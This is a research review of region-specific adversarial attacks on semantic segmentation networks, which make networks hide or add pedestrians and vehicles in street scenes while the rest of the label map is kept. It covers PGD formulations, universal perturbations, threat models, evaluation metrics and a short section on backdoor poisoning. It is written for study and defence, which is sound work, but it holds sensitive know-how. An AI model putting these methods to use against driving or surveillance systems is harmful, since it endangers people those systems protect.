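# Region-specific adversarial attacks on semantic segmentation networks

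## What a region-specific attack is and what the attacker is assumed to know

In semantic segmentation, a neural network gives every pixel of an image a class label, such as road, building, car or person. Developers use it in automated driving, medical imaging and remote sensing, where a program needs an object's outline as well as its class. As with other image classifiers, an attacker can change the network's output by altering the input in a calculated way, often without a human viewer noticing. Researchers call the alteration an adversarial perturbation and the altered image an adversarial example.

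In a region-specific attack, the attacker picks a set of pixels and alters the image so that the network mislabels them while the labels everywhere else stay the same. For example, the network might label a pedestrian as road but still label the buildings, parked cars and sky as before. *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks* (Nakka and Salzmann, 2019) gives a compact mathematical formulation of this kind of attack. Leaving the other labels unchanged helps the attacker because, as Nakka and Salzmann point out, a label map that is wrong everywhere looks unnatural and is much easier for a defence to detect.

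### A label for every pixel

For each pixel, the network computes a probability for every class and assigns the class with the highest probability as the label. Maag, Resner and Fischer (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation*, note that segmentation is therefore pixel-by-pixel classification, which is why attacks on image classifiers carry over to it directly. Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes from German cities used in much of the research, has 19 classes, of which eleven are static, such as road, building and sky, and eight are dynamic, covering people and vehicles. At a common working resolution of 512 by 1024 pixels, a segmentation network makes 524,288 classifications per image, while an image classifier makes one.

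A network learns by reducing a loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. For a single pixel the usual choice is the cross-entropy, *J*. This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class, so it is close to zero when nearly all the probability sits there and large when little does. The loss for the image adds up the pixels:

$$L(X)=\sum_{j=1}^{W\times H} J\big(y_j^{true},\, f(X)_j\big)$$

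Here *X* is the image, *W* and *H* are its width and height, $y_j^{true}$ is the correct label of pixel *j*, and $f(X)_j$ is the network's prediction for that pixel. Some authors divide the sum by the number of pixels, which changes only its scale.

*Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2014), which introduced the fully convolutional network (FCN), notes that when a loss is a sum over positions, its gradient is the sum of the gradients at each position. The same holds when an attacker differentiates with respect to the image instead of the network's weights. Each pixel contributes its own term, so the attacker can keep some terms, reverse the sign of others, or replace the true label with a false one inside a chosen region, using mostly ordinary training code.

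### Why a distant pixel can change a label

A convolutional layer computes each of its values from a small window of the layer beneath it. Stacking layers enlarges the area of the original image that each value depends on, called its receptive field. After three layers with 3 × 3 windows, the receptive field is 7 × 7 pixels (*Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field*, 2021). Receptive fields grow faster when layers skip positions, and they are much larger in working networks. *Semantic Image Segmentation with Deep Convolutional Nets and Fully Connected CRFs* (2014) gives a receptive field of 404 × 404 pixels for VGG-16, an older classification network that researchers adapted for segmentation.

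*Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) states that nothing outside a pixel's receptive field affects the prediction for that pixel. An attacker who can alter only the image outside that field therefore cannot change the pixel's label, however strong the alteration.

Inside the border the influence is very uneven. A pixel at the centre reaches the output along many paths, a pixel at the edge along few. Luo and colleagues worked this out for stacks of convolutions without the usual nonlinear steps between them. Along one axis, with windows two pixels wide and all weights equal to one, the influence of a pixel at position *t* after *n* layers is the binomial coefficient $\binom{n}{t}$, which approaches a bell curve as *n* grows. For windows of width *k* with uniform weights, the standard deviation of the curve is

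$$\sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}$$

Twenty layers of 3 × 3 windows have a theoretical receptive field 41 pixels wide, but the standard deviation of the influence along one axis is only about 3.7 pixels, so nearly all of it comes from the central 15. Doubling the number of layers roughly doubles the theoretical field but widens the influential part by a factor of only 1.4.

Distant pixels can still do harm. The derivation describes idealised networks, and Luo and colleagues observed that the influential area grows during training. The derivation also concerns the average response to a small change in one pixel, whereas an attacker changes thousands of pixels together and chooses the most harmful direction for each.

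Designers have also worked to widen the influential area, because distant context helps a network classify ambiguous pixels. Dilated convolutions widen the window by leaving gaps between the positions it covers. PSPNet, a segmentation network that appears in many attack studies, pools its final features over areas of several sizes and attaches the result to every position. PSANet connects the features at each position to those at all others. DANet uses attention, in which each position receives a weighted sum of the features at all positions. In networks like these, a perturbation in one corner can affect every label through a short path, and Nakka and Salzmann found them far more vulnerable to distant perturbations than a plain FCN.

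Context can also make an attack harder. According to *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (2026), segmentation models use neighbouring pixels and the wider scene to smooth or correct local predictions, which reduces the effect of a perturbation. Pixels near object boundaries change more easily than others, and attacks on pixels that the network classifies with a confidence of 1 have minimal effect. An attacker who wants to remove a whole pedestrian from the segmentation must therefore change the harder interior pixels as well as those near the boundary.

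### Perturbations, their size limit and projected gradient descent

An attacker with no limit on the changes could paint over a pedestrian. Researchers therefore cap the size of the perturbation δ, the array of numbers added to the pixel values. Most use one of two measures. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so a cap of ε lets every value move by up to ε. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A cap on this norm lets the attacker change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly.

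To find the perturbation, the attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Nakka and Salzmann run as follows:

1. Start with δ equal to zero everywhere.
2. Run the network on the altered image and compute the attacker's loss, a formula that is low when the labels are the ones the attacker wants.
3. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the pixel values. It gives, for each value, the direction of change that would raise the loss fastest.
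4. Move δ a small step, α, the opposite way. Under the ℓ∞ limit every value moves by exactly α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Under the ℓ2 limit the attacker divides the gradient by its length, so that the step as a whole has length α.
5. If δ now exceeds the cap, bring it back to the nearest allowed size.
6. Repeat from step 2.

The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size ε. Maag and colleagues call the repeated sign-step version iterative FGSM and keep the name PGD for updates that follow the gradient itself, whereas Nakka and Salzmann call both PGD.

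What counts as a "small" perturbation varies between experiments. Nakka and Salzmann allow at most 100 steps and set the ℓ∞ cap at 100 times the step size, with pixel values between 0 and 1. With a step of 0.0001, the cap is 0.01, or about 2.5 levels on the usual 0–255 scale, which few viewers would notice. With their largest step, 0.005, the cap is 0.5, half the distance from black to white. They also end the search once 90% of the targeted pixels have changed, so a reported rate of 90% reflects the stopping rule and may understate what the attack could do.

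PGD searches for a harmful perturbation, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists. Ruling one out requires a certificate, which is a proof that covers every attack within stated limits.

### Two masks and the preservation term

Nakka and Salzmann describe the attack with two maps of zeros and ones, each the size of the image. The perturbation mask, *M*, has a one at every pixel that the attacker may alter. These pixels form the perturbed area. The fooling mask, *F*, has a one at every pixel whose label the attacker wants to change, and these pixels form the target region. In an untargeted attack any wrong label will do, and the attacker looks for

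$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\delta}\ \sum_{j:\,F_j=1} -J\big(y_j^{pred},\, f(X+M\odot\delta)_j\big)\;+\;\sum_{j:\,F_j=0} J\big(y_j^{pred},\, f(X+M\odot\delta)_j\big)$$

The sign ⊙ multiplies two arrays entry by entry, so *M* ⊙ δ excludes any change outside the perturbed area. $y_j^{pred}$ is the network's label for pixel *j* in the clean image. The solution, δ\*, is the perturbation that minimizes the whole expression while the size of the masked perturbation, $\|M\odot\delta\|_p$, stays below ε, where *p* is 2 or ∞.

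The sum over the target region ($F_j=1$) has a minus sign, so the expression falls as the old labels there become less probable. The preservation term, which is the sum over the rest of the image ($F_j=0$), has no minus sign and rises whenever an old label there loses probability.

In a targeted attack the attacker also chooses the new label, $y_j^{t}$, for each pixel of the target region:

$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\delta}\ \sum_{j:\,F_j=1} J\big(y_j^{t},\, f(X+M\odot\delta)_j\big)\;+\;\sum_{j:\,F_j=0} J\big(y_j^{pred},\, f(X+M\odot\delta)_j\big)$$

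The preservation term is unchanged, but the new label can differ from pixel to pixel. In their driving experiments, Nakka and Salzmann assign every pixel of a person or vehicle to the nearest background class, so that a car on the road is labeled as road.

Both formulas use the network's own prediction on the clean image, not the true label, so the attacker needs no hand-annotated images. The preservation term therefore protects the network's mistakes as well as its correct labels, and an attacker who wants to go unnoticed has no reason to fix those mistakes.

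The two sums can have very different numbers of terms. For a pedestrian of 8,192 pixels in an image of 524,288, there are 63 pixels to preserve for every pixel to change, and the gradient of the preservation term may outweigh that of the other term. Nakka and Salzmann therefore leave out of the loss any pixel that already has the wanted label with a confidence of at least 0.3. For a pixel outside the target region, the wanted label is its old one, so it adds nothing to the loss until the perturbation changes its label or lowers its confidence below 0.3. The preservation term is still only a penalty, so the attacker can accept some damage outside the target region in exchange for more success inside it. Each experiment therefore has to measure that damage.

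### What the attacker chooses

An attack is direct if the perturbed area overlaps the target region. Noise over the whole image is direct, and so is a sticker on the traffic sign it is meant to disguise. An attack is indirect if the masks for these two areas share no pixels, or $M\odot F=0$. Nakka and Salzmann give the example of a sticker on a building that makes nearby cars and pedestrians vanish from the label map. An indirect attacker needs access only to some fixed surface in view, not to the people or vehicles concerned, but the attack depends entirely on information travelling through the network from that surface to the target region.

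The attack can also use either faint noise or a visible patch. Faint noise escapes notice because every change is slight, and it often covers a large share of the image. An adversarial patch fills a small area with a strong, visible pattern, so researchers limit its area but hardly limit its contrast. A passer-by may take the patch for a poster or graffiti. A remote patch, meant to change labels at a distance from itself, is both visible and indirect.

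An attacker can compute a perturbation for one image or a universal perturbation for any image. The first kind requires the image in advance, and against a moving camera the attacker would have to run PGD again for every frame. To compute a universal perturbation, the attacker averages the objective over a set of sample images and looks for a single δ that lowers the average. The samples must be similar to the images the victim will process, but all the computation happens beforehand. Nakka and Salzmann trained a universal patch on 100 Cityscapes images and tested it on 400 others, capping the change to any pixel value at 0.3. They kept the patch at the centre of the image because learning its position proved unstable. Their universal attack measures how far damage spreads, but it is not region-specific because it sets *F* to one at every pixel, leaving no pixels whose predictions must be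 preserved.

Finally, the attack may be digital or physical. A digital attacker has to change the image after the camera has recorded it and before the network processes it. Anyone who uploads pictures to an online service can do so, but attacking a car this way would require malicious software on board or a tampered camera link. A physical attacker only needs access to the scene, but the pattern must still work despite changes in distance, angle and light, as well as the camera's own distortions. The US standards institute's guide to attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) describes a common remedy, expectation over transformation, which aims to make a perturbation withstand such changes. Nakka and Salzmann motivate their work with physical stickers but ran their experiments on image files, and noise that works in a file may well not work once it is printed and photographed.

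### What the attacker knows

PGD needs the gradient, and the gradient needs the network's weights. Most studies of region-specific attacks simply grant them to the attacker. NIST defines such a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including training data and architecture, and describes a range of weaker positions down to black-box attackers, who know next to nothing about the system and may at most send it queries. Applied to segmentation, the positions look roughly like this:

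| Access | What the attacker can do | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|
| White-box: architecture and weights | Compute exact gradients and run PGD | The developer, an insider, a thief of the model; anyone at all if the product runs a published model |
| Grey-box: part of the system, such as the architecture without the weights | Build a close imitation and attack that | A former employee, a supplier, a reader of the technical documentation |
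| Black-box with scores: class probabilities in reply to queries | Estimate the gradient from many queries | A customer of a cloud service that returns confidences |
| Black-box with labels only | Try changes and keep those that alter the label map | A customer of a service that returns the finished map |
| Black-box without queries | Attack a different model and hope that the perturbation transfers | Anyone with similar images and enough computing power |

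Two recent methods illustrate the black-box settings. *SegPAR* (2026) first queries the victim model for its label map, then divides the image by predicted class and searches the pixels of one class at a time, because a search over the whole image tends to spend its queries on a few large or easily changed regions. *SegTrans* (2025) computes the perturbation on a surrogate model that the attacker holds. At every step it uses gradients from several randomly chosen regions, so that the result depends less on the surrogate's peculiarities.

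Nakka and Salzmann give three reasons for assuming white-box access. A defence should face the strongest attack available. Model extraction, the reconstruction of a model from its outputs to queries, can give an outsider a close copy of the deployed network. Finally, earlier work had found that perturbations transfer poorly between segmentation architectures, especially in targeted attacks. Testing defences against a worst case is a good reason to run white-box experiments, but it is little evidence of who could mount such an attack in practice. If a perturbation made for one network usually fails on another, white-box success rates are too high an estimate of the danger from an attacker who has no copy of the victim network.

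An attacker may know the network without knowing its defence. NIST counts knowledge of the defence as part of white-box knowledge. Maag and colleagues, who propose an attack detector, assume instead that the attacker may know everything about the segmentation network but does not know the detector. A defence-aware attack, which is optimised against the model and its defence together, is a harder test than one that ignores the defence.

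Attackers outside the laboratory may use simpler methods than researchers do. NIST reports a study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the image classifier had marked as uncertain and identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, with no sign of gradient-based optimisation. Although this evidence comes from another field, it is a reason not to treat white-box experiments as forecasts of how criminals will behave.

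### Backdoors planted in training

The attacks described so far target a trained network that nobody has tampered with. In a backdoor attack, the attacker instead adds altered images and label maps to the training data, so the network learns to react to a trigger, such as a particular sticker. *Poisoning the Pixels* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a network behaves normally on clean images and produces the attacker's labels when the trigger appears.

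A backdoor attack can look like a region-specific attack at test time. One of the backdoors that Zhang and colleagues study acts on single objects. A car with the trigger, which can be a printed patch, is labeled as road, while the cars beside it keep their labels. According to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the images at test time. The attacker doesn't need the victim's weights, however, and Zhang and colleagues assume no access to them. A region-specific attack at test time doesn't require control over training, but the attacker must find a weakness that the network already has. *ConSeg* (2025), another backdoor study, makes the same distinction, though it adds that techniques from test-time attacks could help in designing triggers. Training on clean data prevents backdoors but doesn't protect against ordinary adversarial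 perturbations.

### How studies measure success

The most direct measure is the regional success rate, which counts only pixels inside the target region. It is the share of those pixels whose label changed in an untargeted attack, or the share that took the attacker's chosen label in a targeted one. The untargeted rate does not measure how serious the errors are. If an attack changes every pixel of a pedestrian from "person" to "rider", which are separate classes in Cityscapes, the rate is 100%, but a car that brakes for people would presumably still brake.

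Measures designed for ordinary segmentation can change very little under a region-specific attack. Suppose a 512 by 1024 pixel image shows one pedestrian in a region 64 pixels wide and 128 high, which is 8,192 pixels, or 1.6% of the image. An attack relabels all of these pixels as road and changes no other labels, so the regional success rate is 100%. Overall pixel accuracy, the share of all pixels with the correct label, falls by at most 1.6 points, and by less if the network had already mislabelled part of the pedestrian. A drop from 95% to 93.4% would give little indication that the pedestrian had disappeared from the segmentation.

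Mean intersection over union (mIoU) is a somewhat better measure. For each class, it divides the number of pixels that carry the class in both the prediction and the reference by the number that carry it in at least one of them, then averages the results over all classes. *Small Objects Matters in Weakly-supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2023) explains that mIoU, unlike per-class accuracy, penalizes pixels wrongly assigned to a class, but object size still distorts the score. If the network had labelled everything correctly and the pedestrian is the only person in the image, erasing the pedestrian lowers the score for "person" from 1 to 0 and the mean over 19 classes by a little over 5 percentage points. But most studies pool the pixels of the whole data set before dividing. If the data contain a hundred such pedestrians and one is erased, the score for "person" drops from 1 to 0.99 and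 the mean drops by about 0.05 percentage points.

*The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016) warns that the pooled measure favours objects that cover a large area, and introduces a variant that gives the pixels of small objects more weight. *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation* (2023) recommends also computing the score per image or per object. This reduces the bias and shows the worst cases, which are of more interest than averages when studying attacks.

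Nakka and Salzmann avoid the problem by computing both the success rate and mIoU only inside the fooling mask. Their mIoU compares the attacked prediction with the prediction on the clean image rather than with the true labels, so it isn't comparable to an ordinary mIoU from another paper. A value of 0.00 in their tables means that no pixel inside the mask kept its original predicted class.

A regional measure, in turn, misses changes outside the target region. An attack that made the network label the entire image as road would also score 100% on our pedestrian, so a study of region-specific attacks has to report what happened to the other pixels too. Nakka and Salzmann found that in most of their tests at least about 98% of those pixels kept their labels. How good that is depends on the size of the target. Their main experiments used 150 Cityscapes images in which vehicles cover at least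 8% of the picture, or about 42,000 pixels, so 2% of the remainder is fewer than 10,000 pixels. Around the single pedestrian, 2% would be 10,322 pixels, more than the pedestrian covers.

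## Digital experiments that may alter the whole image to damage one part of the output

An attacker has the most freedom when the noise may cover the whole image. In *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation*, Fischer, Kumar and colleagues (2017) used such noise to hide every pedestrian in a street scene while keeping the other labels. They attacked FCN-8s, a version of the fully convolutional network built on VGG-16. It reached an mIoU of 55.5% on Cityscapes, compared with 77% to 82% for the five newer networks that Maag and colleagues tested. The 2017 figures are therefore outdated, but later studies still use the same experimental design.

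Fischer and colleagues gave the attack a false label map in which every pixel that the network had labelled "person" received another class and every other pixel kept its label. The attack took repeated sign-gradient steps towards this map, each moving a pixel value by one level on the 0–255 scale. When the total change to each pixel value was capped at 10 levels, the attack ran for about a dozen steps. On average over the Cityscapes validation images, more than 85% of the person pixels then changed class and more than 97% of the other pixels kept theirs.

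The first figure is the untargeted regional success rate, with all person pixels as the target region. The second is the share of background pixels that kept their label, where "background" means everything the network had not labelled as a person. Both compare the network's predictions on the altered and clean images, so the first excludes any pedestrian the network missed in the clean image.

In the earlier example of a single pedestrian, a preserved share of 97% would still mean about 15,500 changed pixels elsewhere, nearly twice the pedestrian's area. Whether anyone would notice depends on where those pixels lie, which the share does not show. Ordinary predictions often contain thin errors along the edges of buildings, but rarely a solid block of "sky" in the road.

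Fischer and colleagues also deleted all of the finished noise except the part on the person pixels. The remaining noise could still hide a majority of those pixels, though the share fell at small noise caps and recovered at larger ones. They concluded that the noise on the people matters most. They did not optimise the noise again for the smaller area, so an attacker confined to that area from the start could probably do better.

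### Building the false labels

A network that labelled every hidden pedestrian as "sky" would arouse suspicion. Fischer and colleagues therefore gave each hidden pixel the label of the nearest pixel that was not a person:

$$y_j^{t}=y_{k(j)}^{pred},\qquad k(j)=\arg\min_{k:\,F_k=0}\ \big[(r_k-r_j)^2+(c_k-c_j)^2\big]$$

Here *r* and *c* are the row and column of a pixel, and $F_k=0$ marks the pixels outside the target region. If a pedestrian stands on a pavement in front of a wall, the pixels around the feet are relabelled as pavement and those around the shoulders as wall. This gives the attacker a plausible segmentation of the same street without the pedestrian.

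The search for the nearest neighbour takes time and can produce odd shapes. In *Fast Category-Hidden Adversarial Attack Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2021) measured an average search time of 0.394 seconds per image. They proposed two replacements that use the network's class scores and need no search. The "dot-based" rule, which took 0.075 seconds, adds the hidden class's score at each pixel to the highest-scoring other class, so the pixel gets its second most likely label. The "line-based" rule, which took 0.006 seconds, finds the class with the highest total score in each row of the image, excluding the hidden class ("person"), and moves the row's "person" scores to that class. It relies on neighbouring pixels in a row of a street scene often having the same class.

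The shapes matter more when the hidden area is large. When Zhu and colleagues hid all buildings, the nearest-neighbour rule enlarged small groups of person pixels many times over, because those pixels were the nearest neighbours of many building pixels. The dot-based rule left holes and broken edges. Zhu and colleagues judged the line-based rule's maps to be the most natural.

Zhu and colleagues tested the three rules on U-Net, a network common in medical imaging, with small images of 256 by 256 pixels and only five classes. Each attack ran until the network labelled no pixel as the hidden class, so the hidden share is 100% by construction. They judged the rest of the output by eye and didn't report a preserved share, so the study is informative about speed and noise but gives little evidence of whether the damage stayed confined to the hidden class. On Cityscapes, the line-based attack hid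 people in 0.50 seconds on average, against 0.68 for the nearest-neighbour attack, and buildings in 5.2 seconds against 12.3. The Cityscapes results for people contradict their conclusion that the line-based and dot-based rules are always better than nearest neighbour, because the nearest-neighbour attack needed the least noise of the three and was slightly faster than the dot-based one.

### Why damage and preservation compete

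Because receptive fields overlap, changing one input pixel affects many output labels. Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017) point out in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* that the gradients for two output pixels may point in opposite directions. A change that makes the network more likely to label a pedestrian as road may also make it more likely to label the adjacent car as road.

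Cross-entropy makes the conflict worse because it still produces a gradient at pixels that already have the wanted label. For a single pixel, the derivative of the loss with respect to the score of the wanted class is that class's probability minus 1. Suppose the false label wanted for a pedestrian pixel has a probability of 0.01, while 63 background pixels each keep their original label, as wanted, with a probability of 0.9. The derivative then has size 0.99 for the pedestrian pixel and 0.1 for each background pixel, or 6.3 for the background in total. If the background gradients all oppose the pedestrian gradient, they determine the direction of the step.

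Metzen and colleagues dealt with this in two ways. They left out of the loss any pixel that already has the wanted label with a confidence above 0.75, a device that Nakka and Salzmann later used with a threshold of 0.3. They also weighted the two parts of the objective:

$$\frac{1}{WH}\Big[\,\omega\sum_{j:\,F_j=1}J\big(y_j^{t},f(X+\delta)_j\big)+(1-\omega)\sum_{j:\,F_j=0}J\big(y_j^{pred},f(X+\delta)_j\big)\Big]$$

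With ω = 1 the attacker optimizes only for hiding pedestrians, with ω = 0 only for preserving the background, and with ω = 0.5 every pixel has the same weight. In the example with 63 background pixels for each pedestrian pixel, the two sums have equal total weight when ω is about 0.984. Metzen and colleagues chose 0.9999, which gives a pedestrian pixel 9,999 times the weight of a background pixel.

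The experiments of Zhu and colleagues also support this account. Their nearest-neighbour attack aims for a probability of exactly 1 for the chosen class at every pixel, including the background. Their own rules aim to keep the background scores unchanged, so an undisturbed background pixel already meets its target. The difference had little effect with large steps, but with the smallest steps the nearest-neighbour attack needed 32 iterations on average, compared with 14 for the dot-based attack, and its mean squared noise was three times as high (1.04 against 0.34). Zhu and colleagues attribute the extra iterations to background pixels that the noise pushed into the "person" class and the attack then had to correct.

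### One perturbation for every image

Fischer and colleagues computed new noise for each image. Metzen and colleagues, including the same four researchers, looked for a universal perturbation that hides pedestrians in images the attacker has never seen. They had not expected such patterns to exist, because overlapping receptive fields leave little freedom to choose the noise for each output pixel separately.

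A pattern the size of the image has more than 1.5 million adjustable values and can overfit the training images. One study reduced that number by optimising a square tile of 512 by 512 pixels and repeating it across the image. Smaller tiles hid more pedestrian pixels in new images but preserved less of the background.

They tried two kinds of false label map. In a dynamic target segmentation, the map follows the scene, and only the hidden class disappears, replaced by its nearest neighbours. They trained the noise on 1,700 Cityscapes images that contain pedestrians and tested it on the validation images, with a cap of 10 levels and an FCN-8s that reached an mIoU of 64.8%. The results depend heavily on the weight:

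| Weight on hiding, ω | Pedestrian pixels hidden | Background pixels preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain sum) | 41% | 96% |
| 0.9 | 70% | 94% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 91% |
| 0.999 | 88% | 89% |
| 0.9999 | 92% | 86% |

Each gain in the middle column comes with more disturbed background in the last column. Raising the weight from 0.999 to 0.9999 hides another 4% of the pedestrian pixels and disturbs another 3% of the background, which in the running example is about 330 more pedestrian pixels hidden and 15,500 more background pixels disturbed. At the weight Metzen and colleagues chose, 14% of the background changes, which in that image would be an area almost nine times the size of the pedestrian. They say that a person who looked closely at the output would probably become suspicious, because the label map looks patchy.

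Raising the noise cap slightly eases the conflict between hiding pedestrians and preserving the background. On new images, a cap of 5 levels hid 81% of pedestrian pixels and preserved 85% of the background, while a cap of 20 hid 93% and preserved 87%. On the training images, the attack already hid all pedestrian pixels at 10 levels, so raising the cap to 20 improved only background preservation, from 87% to 89%. Noise computed separately for each image achieved both goals almost perfectly. The poor preservation therefore comes largely from using one pattern for all images and isn't evidence of a general limit on region-specific attacks.

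In a static target segmentation, the attacker chooses one label map and tries to make the network output it whatever the camera records. Metzen and colleagues gave the example of a fixed surveillance camera, where an attacker could save the label map of the empty shop and make the network repeat it during a burglary. Most of that map would still be correct, so the attack would effectively change only the region with the burglars. Cityscapes has no fixed cameras, so they tested a harder case, using the label map of an unrelated street as the target. With the perturbation capped at 10 levels, 91.0% of the pixels in new images took the label from that map, compared with 60.9% at 2 levels and 96.3% at 20. Some of this agreement would occur without an attack because, as Maag and colleagues note, road and buildings occupy much the same places in most street scenes. The test measures how much control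 the attacker has over the output, but it can't measure how well the attack preserves labels outside the target region, because that region covers the whole image.

The noise also worked on CamVid, another collection of driving scenes, without further training. The dynamic version hid 84.5% of the pedestrian pixels there and preserved 79.6% of the background. When Metzen and colleagues applied the static noise made for FCN-8s to a PSPNet, the network's mIoU fell from 75.8% to 8.8%, but the overlap between its output and the attacker's chosen map was only 9.5%, so the attacker no longer controlled what replaced the correct output.

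### Removing, adding and moving objects

In *Semantically Stealthy Adversarial Attacks against Segmentation Models*, Chen, Wang and Crandall (2021) trained a second network, the generator, to produce noise fitted to each image in a single pass, without running PGD again. During training, they froze the victim network, added the generator's noise to each image and adjusted the generator to bring the victim's output closer to the false label map. They capped the noise at 10 levels, as in the earlier studies.

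The generator has a second output branch that learns ordinary segmentation of the clean image. Chen and colleagues reasoned that learning to locate objects would also help the generator learn where to put the noise. Without this branch, the share of successfully changed pixels fell from 74.7% to 62.9% on Cityscapes, and by 8 to 12 percentage points on the other two datasets.

They tested three manipulations on people and riders. The first removes them, giving each pixel its second-likeliest label for the sake of speed. In the second, the network labels an area as a person where there is none, with the outline taken from an outside mask. The third combines the two, so that a person seems to have moved. The first number in each cell is the share of target pixels that took the false label, and the second is the share of other pixels that kept their label, all against FCN-8s:

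| Dataset | Remove | Add | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 74.7% / 91.4% | 91.3% / 92.8% | 67.7% / 88.7% |
| BDD100K (driving images) | 66.6% / 97.1% | 68.7% / 92.5% | 66.5% / 90.6% |
| Mapillary Vistas (street photographs) | 68.4% / 96.4% | 78.7% / 88.6% | 56.1% / 85.4% |

Adding people was easier than removing them on all three datasets, though only slightly on BDD100K. Chen and colleagues suggest that the network can predict an added person without supporting context, whereas the area left by a removed person has to blend into the surroundings. They also suggest that an object that doesn't fit its surroundings makes the rest of the output harder to preserve. The results on BDD100K and Mapillary are consistent with this, but on Cityscapes the preserved share was slightly higher for adding than for removing. Moving a person was the hardest task on all three datasets, as one would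 expect, because the perturbation has to change two regions.

These results come from a generator 4% of the victim's size. A generator about twice as large as the victim changed more than 96% of the target pixels on each dataset. Chen and colleagues do not report what share of the other pixels was preserved in that case, so the large generator may have succeeded partly by damaging the output elsewhere, as the high weights did in Metzen and colleagues' experiments.

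### The same test on transformer models

Many newer segmentation networks are transformers, which use attention throughout, so even their first layers connect distant parts of the image. This could help the attacker, because noise anywhere in the image can affect the output in the target region, or hinder the attacker, because the same noise can also affect the output elsewhere.

Maag and colleagues come closest to repeating the 2017 experiments. They ran both of Metzen's attacks on two transformers, SETR and SegFormer, and on three convolutional networks, and added an attack that relabels all pedestrians or all cars as street. The transformers were often more robust, SegFormer more so than SETR. But they measured the share of all pixels with a wrong label, which rises both when an attack hides its target and when it accidentally damages the background, so it can't be used to determine how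 much of the pedestrian disappeared from a transformer's output. They report low values for the attacks that delete a class, and attribute them to the large part of the map that stays unchanged.

More recent studies provide strong evidence that faint noise can reduce transformers' accuracy to almost zero. Liang and Pun (2026), in *A Unified Spatial Alignment Framework for Highly Transferable Transformation-Based Attacks*, report that ten steps of an existing white-box attack at a cap of 10 levels cut SegFormer's mIoU on Cityscapes from 71.94% to 0.05%. The same attack cut that of DeepLabV3, a convolutional network, from 68.42% to 0.06%, so the transformer was no more robust. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) cautions against relying on short attacks. Mask2Former, another transformer, seemed slightly more robust than its rivals after 20 steps of PGD, but after 40 steps at a cap of only 2 levels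 on ADE20K, a collection of everyday scenes, its mIoU was 0.35% and SegFormer's was 3.8%.

Universal noise also works against newer models. *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (2026) studies models that segment whatever a user names in a text prompt. One noise pattern lowered the mIoU on images from 78.42% to 3.96%.

None of these attacks is designed to preserve any of the original output, so none involves a conflict between hiding and preserving. Liang and Pun ran a targeted attack with a perturbation cap of 16 levels and 200 steps, but it was on DeepLabV3, and its target replaced the entire output with a map of eight large blocks.

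One study of visible patches, *SwitchPatch* (2025), suggests that the conflict may be sharper in transformers. Its loss gives extra weight to the pixels of the object under attack. In the first of its three scenarios, removing that weight reduced the success rate from 83.1% to 10.7% on SegFormer and from 83.0% to 8.5% on SETR, but only from 90.3% to 87.8% on DeepLabV3. The other two scenarios show the same pattern. These figures may not hold for faint noise, which is a different kind of perturbation, but they suggest that an attacker who reuses a method from 2017 without adjusting the weights could fail on a transformer and mistake that failure for robustness. None of these studies reports, for transformers, the hidden and preserved shares that Fischer and colleagues reported for FCN-8s.

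### From image files to real scenes

One successful perturbation proves that a network has the weakness, and averages over hundreds of validation images show that the weakness is common in the networks tested. These results establish that faint noise can make FCN-8s miss most pedestrian pixels while leaving its predictions for most other pixels unchanged. All four hiding studies computed the noise using the attacked network's own gradients, and an attacker who can only send queries has a harder task.

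The experiments cannot show that anyone could do the same to a physical scene. The noise has to change nearly every pixel by a few levels, in the sky and on the road as much as on the pedestrian, and each change has to be applied to the right pixel. Metzen and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires precise control over the digital image, and in 2017 they knew of no practical attack on a driving or surveillance system. With their universal noise, the attacker need not know the image in advance, but they left the other obstacles to future work. Someone with access only to the street can alter just a few surfaces, and the noise in these experiments was never optimised under that restriction.

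## Experiments that alter one area and measure the damage in another

Two studies optimise noise for a restricted area and measure how the labels change elsewhere. Nakka and Salzmann let the attacker alter only the static parts of a street scene to relabel the vehicles and people. In *Benchmarking the spatial robustness of DNNs via natural and adversarial localized corruptions* (*Pattern Recognition*, 2026), Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and colleagues confine the noise to a small square and count the errors outside it. Both studies work on image files and give the attacker the network's weights.

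### Attacking vehicles and people from the background

Nakka and Salzmann used publicly available models of FCN, PSPNet, PSANet, DANet and a dilated residual network (DRN). All of their 150 Cityscapes images contain cars, and 115 contain people. The supplement to their 2019 preprint explains that they chose images with large vehicles because a small object lies within the immediate receptive field of its surroundings, so an attack on it might not mean much. Vehicles therefore probably make up most of the target region, and because the tables give a single success rate for all vehicles and people together, we can't tell how many pedestrians disappeared.

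In the first test, the attacker could alter every pixel that the network labeled as a static class, up to the edge of the objects. Very faint noise was enough against most of the networks. With the noise capped at 0.01 (about 2.5 levels), 85% of the target pixels took the attacker's label in PSPNet and PSANet, 79% in DANet and 56% in DRN, but only 29% in FCN. With a cap ten times as high, FCN reached 55% and the other four reached between 84% and 90%. The search stops at 90%.

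This test can't separate short-range from long-range influence, because a car's edge pixels are only a few pixels away from road that the attacker controls. Nakka and Salzmann therefore repeated it, letting the attacker alter only static pixels at least *d* pixels away from every vehicle and person, with changes capped at half the pixel range. The table shows the targeted regional success rate at each distance. The U-Net row and the last column come from the preprint's supplement.

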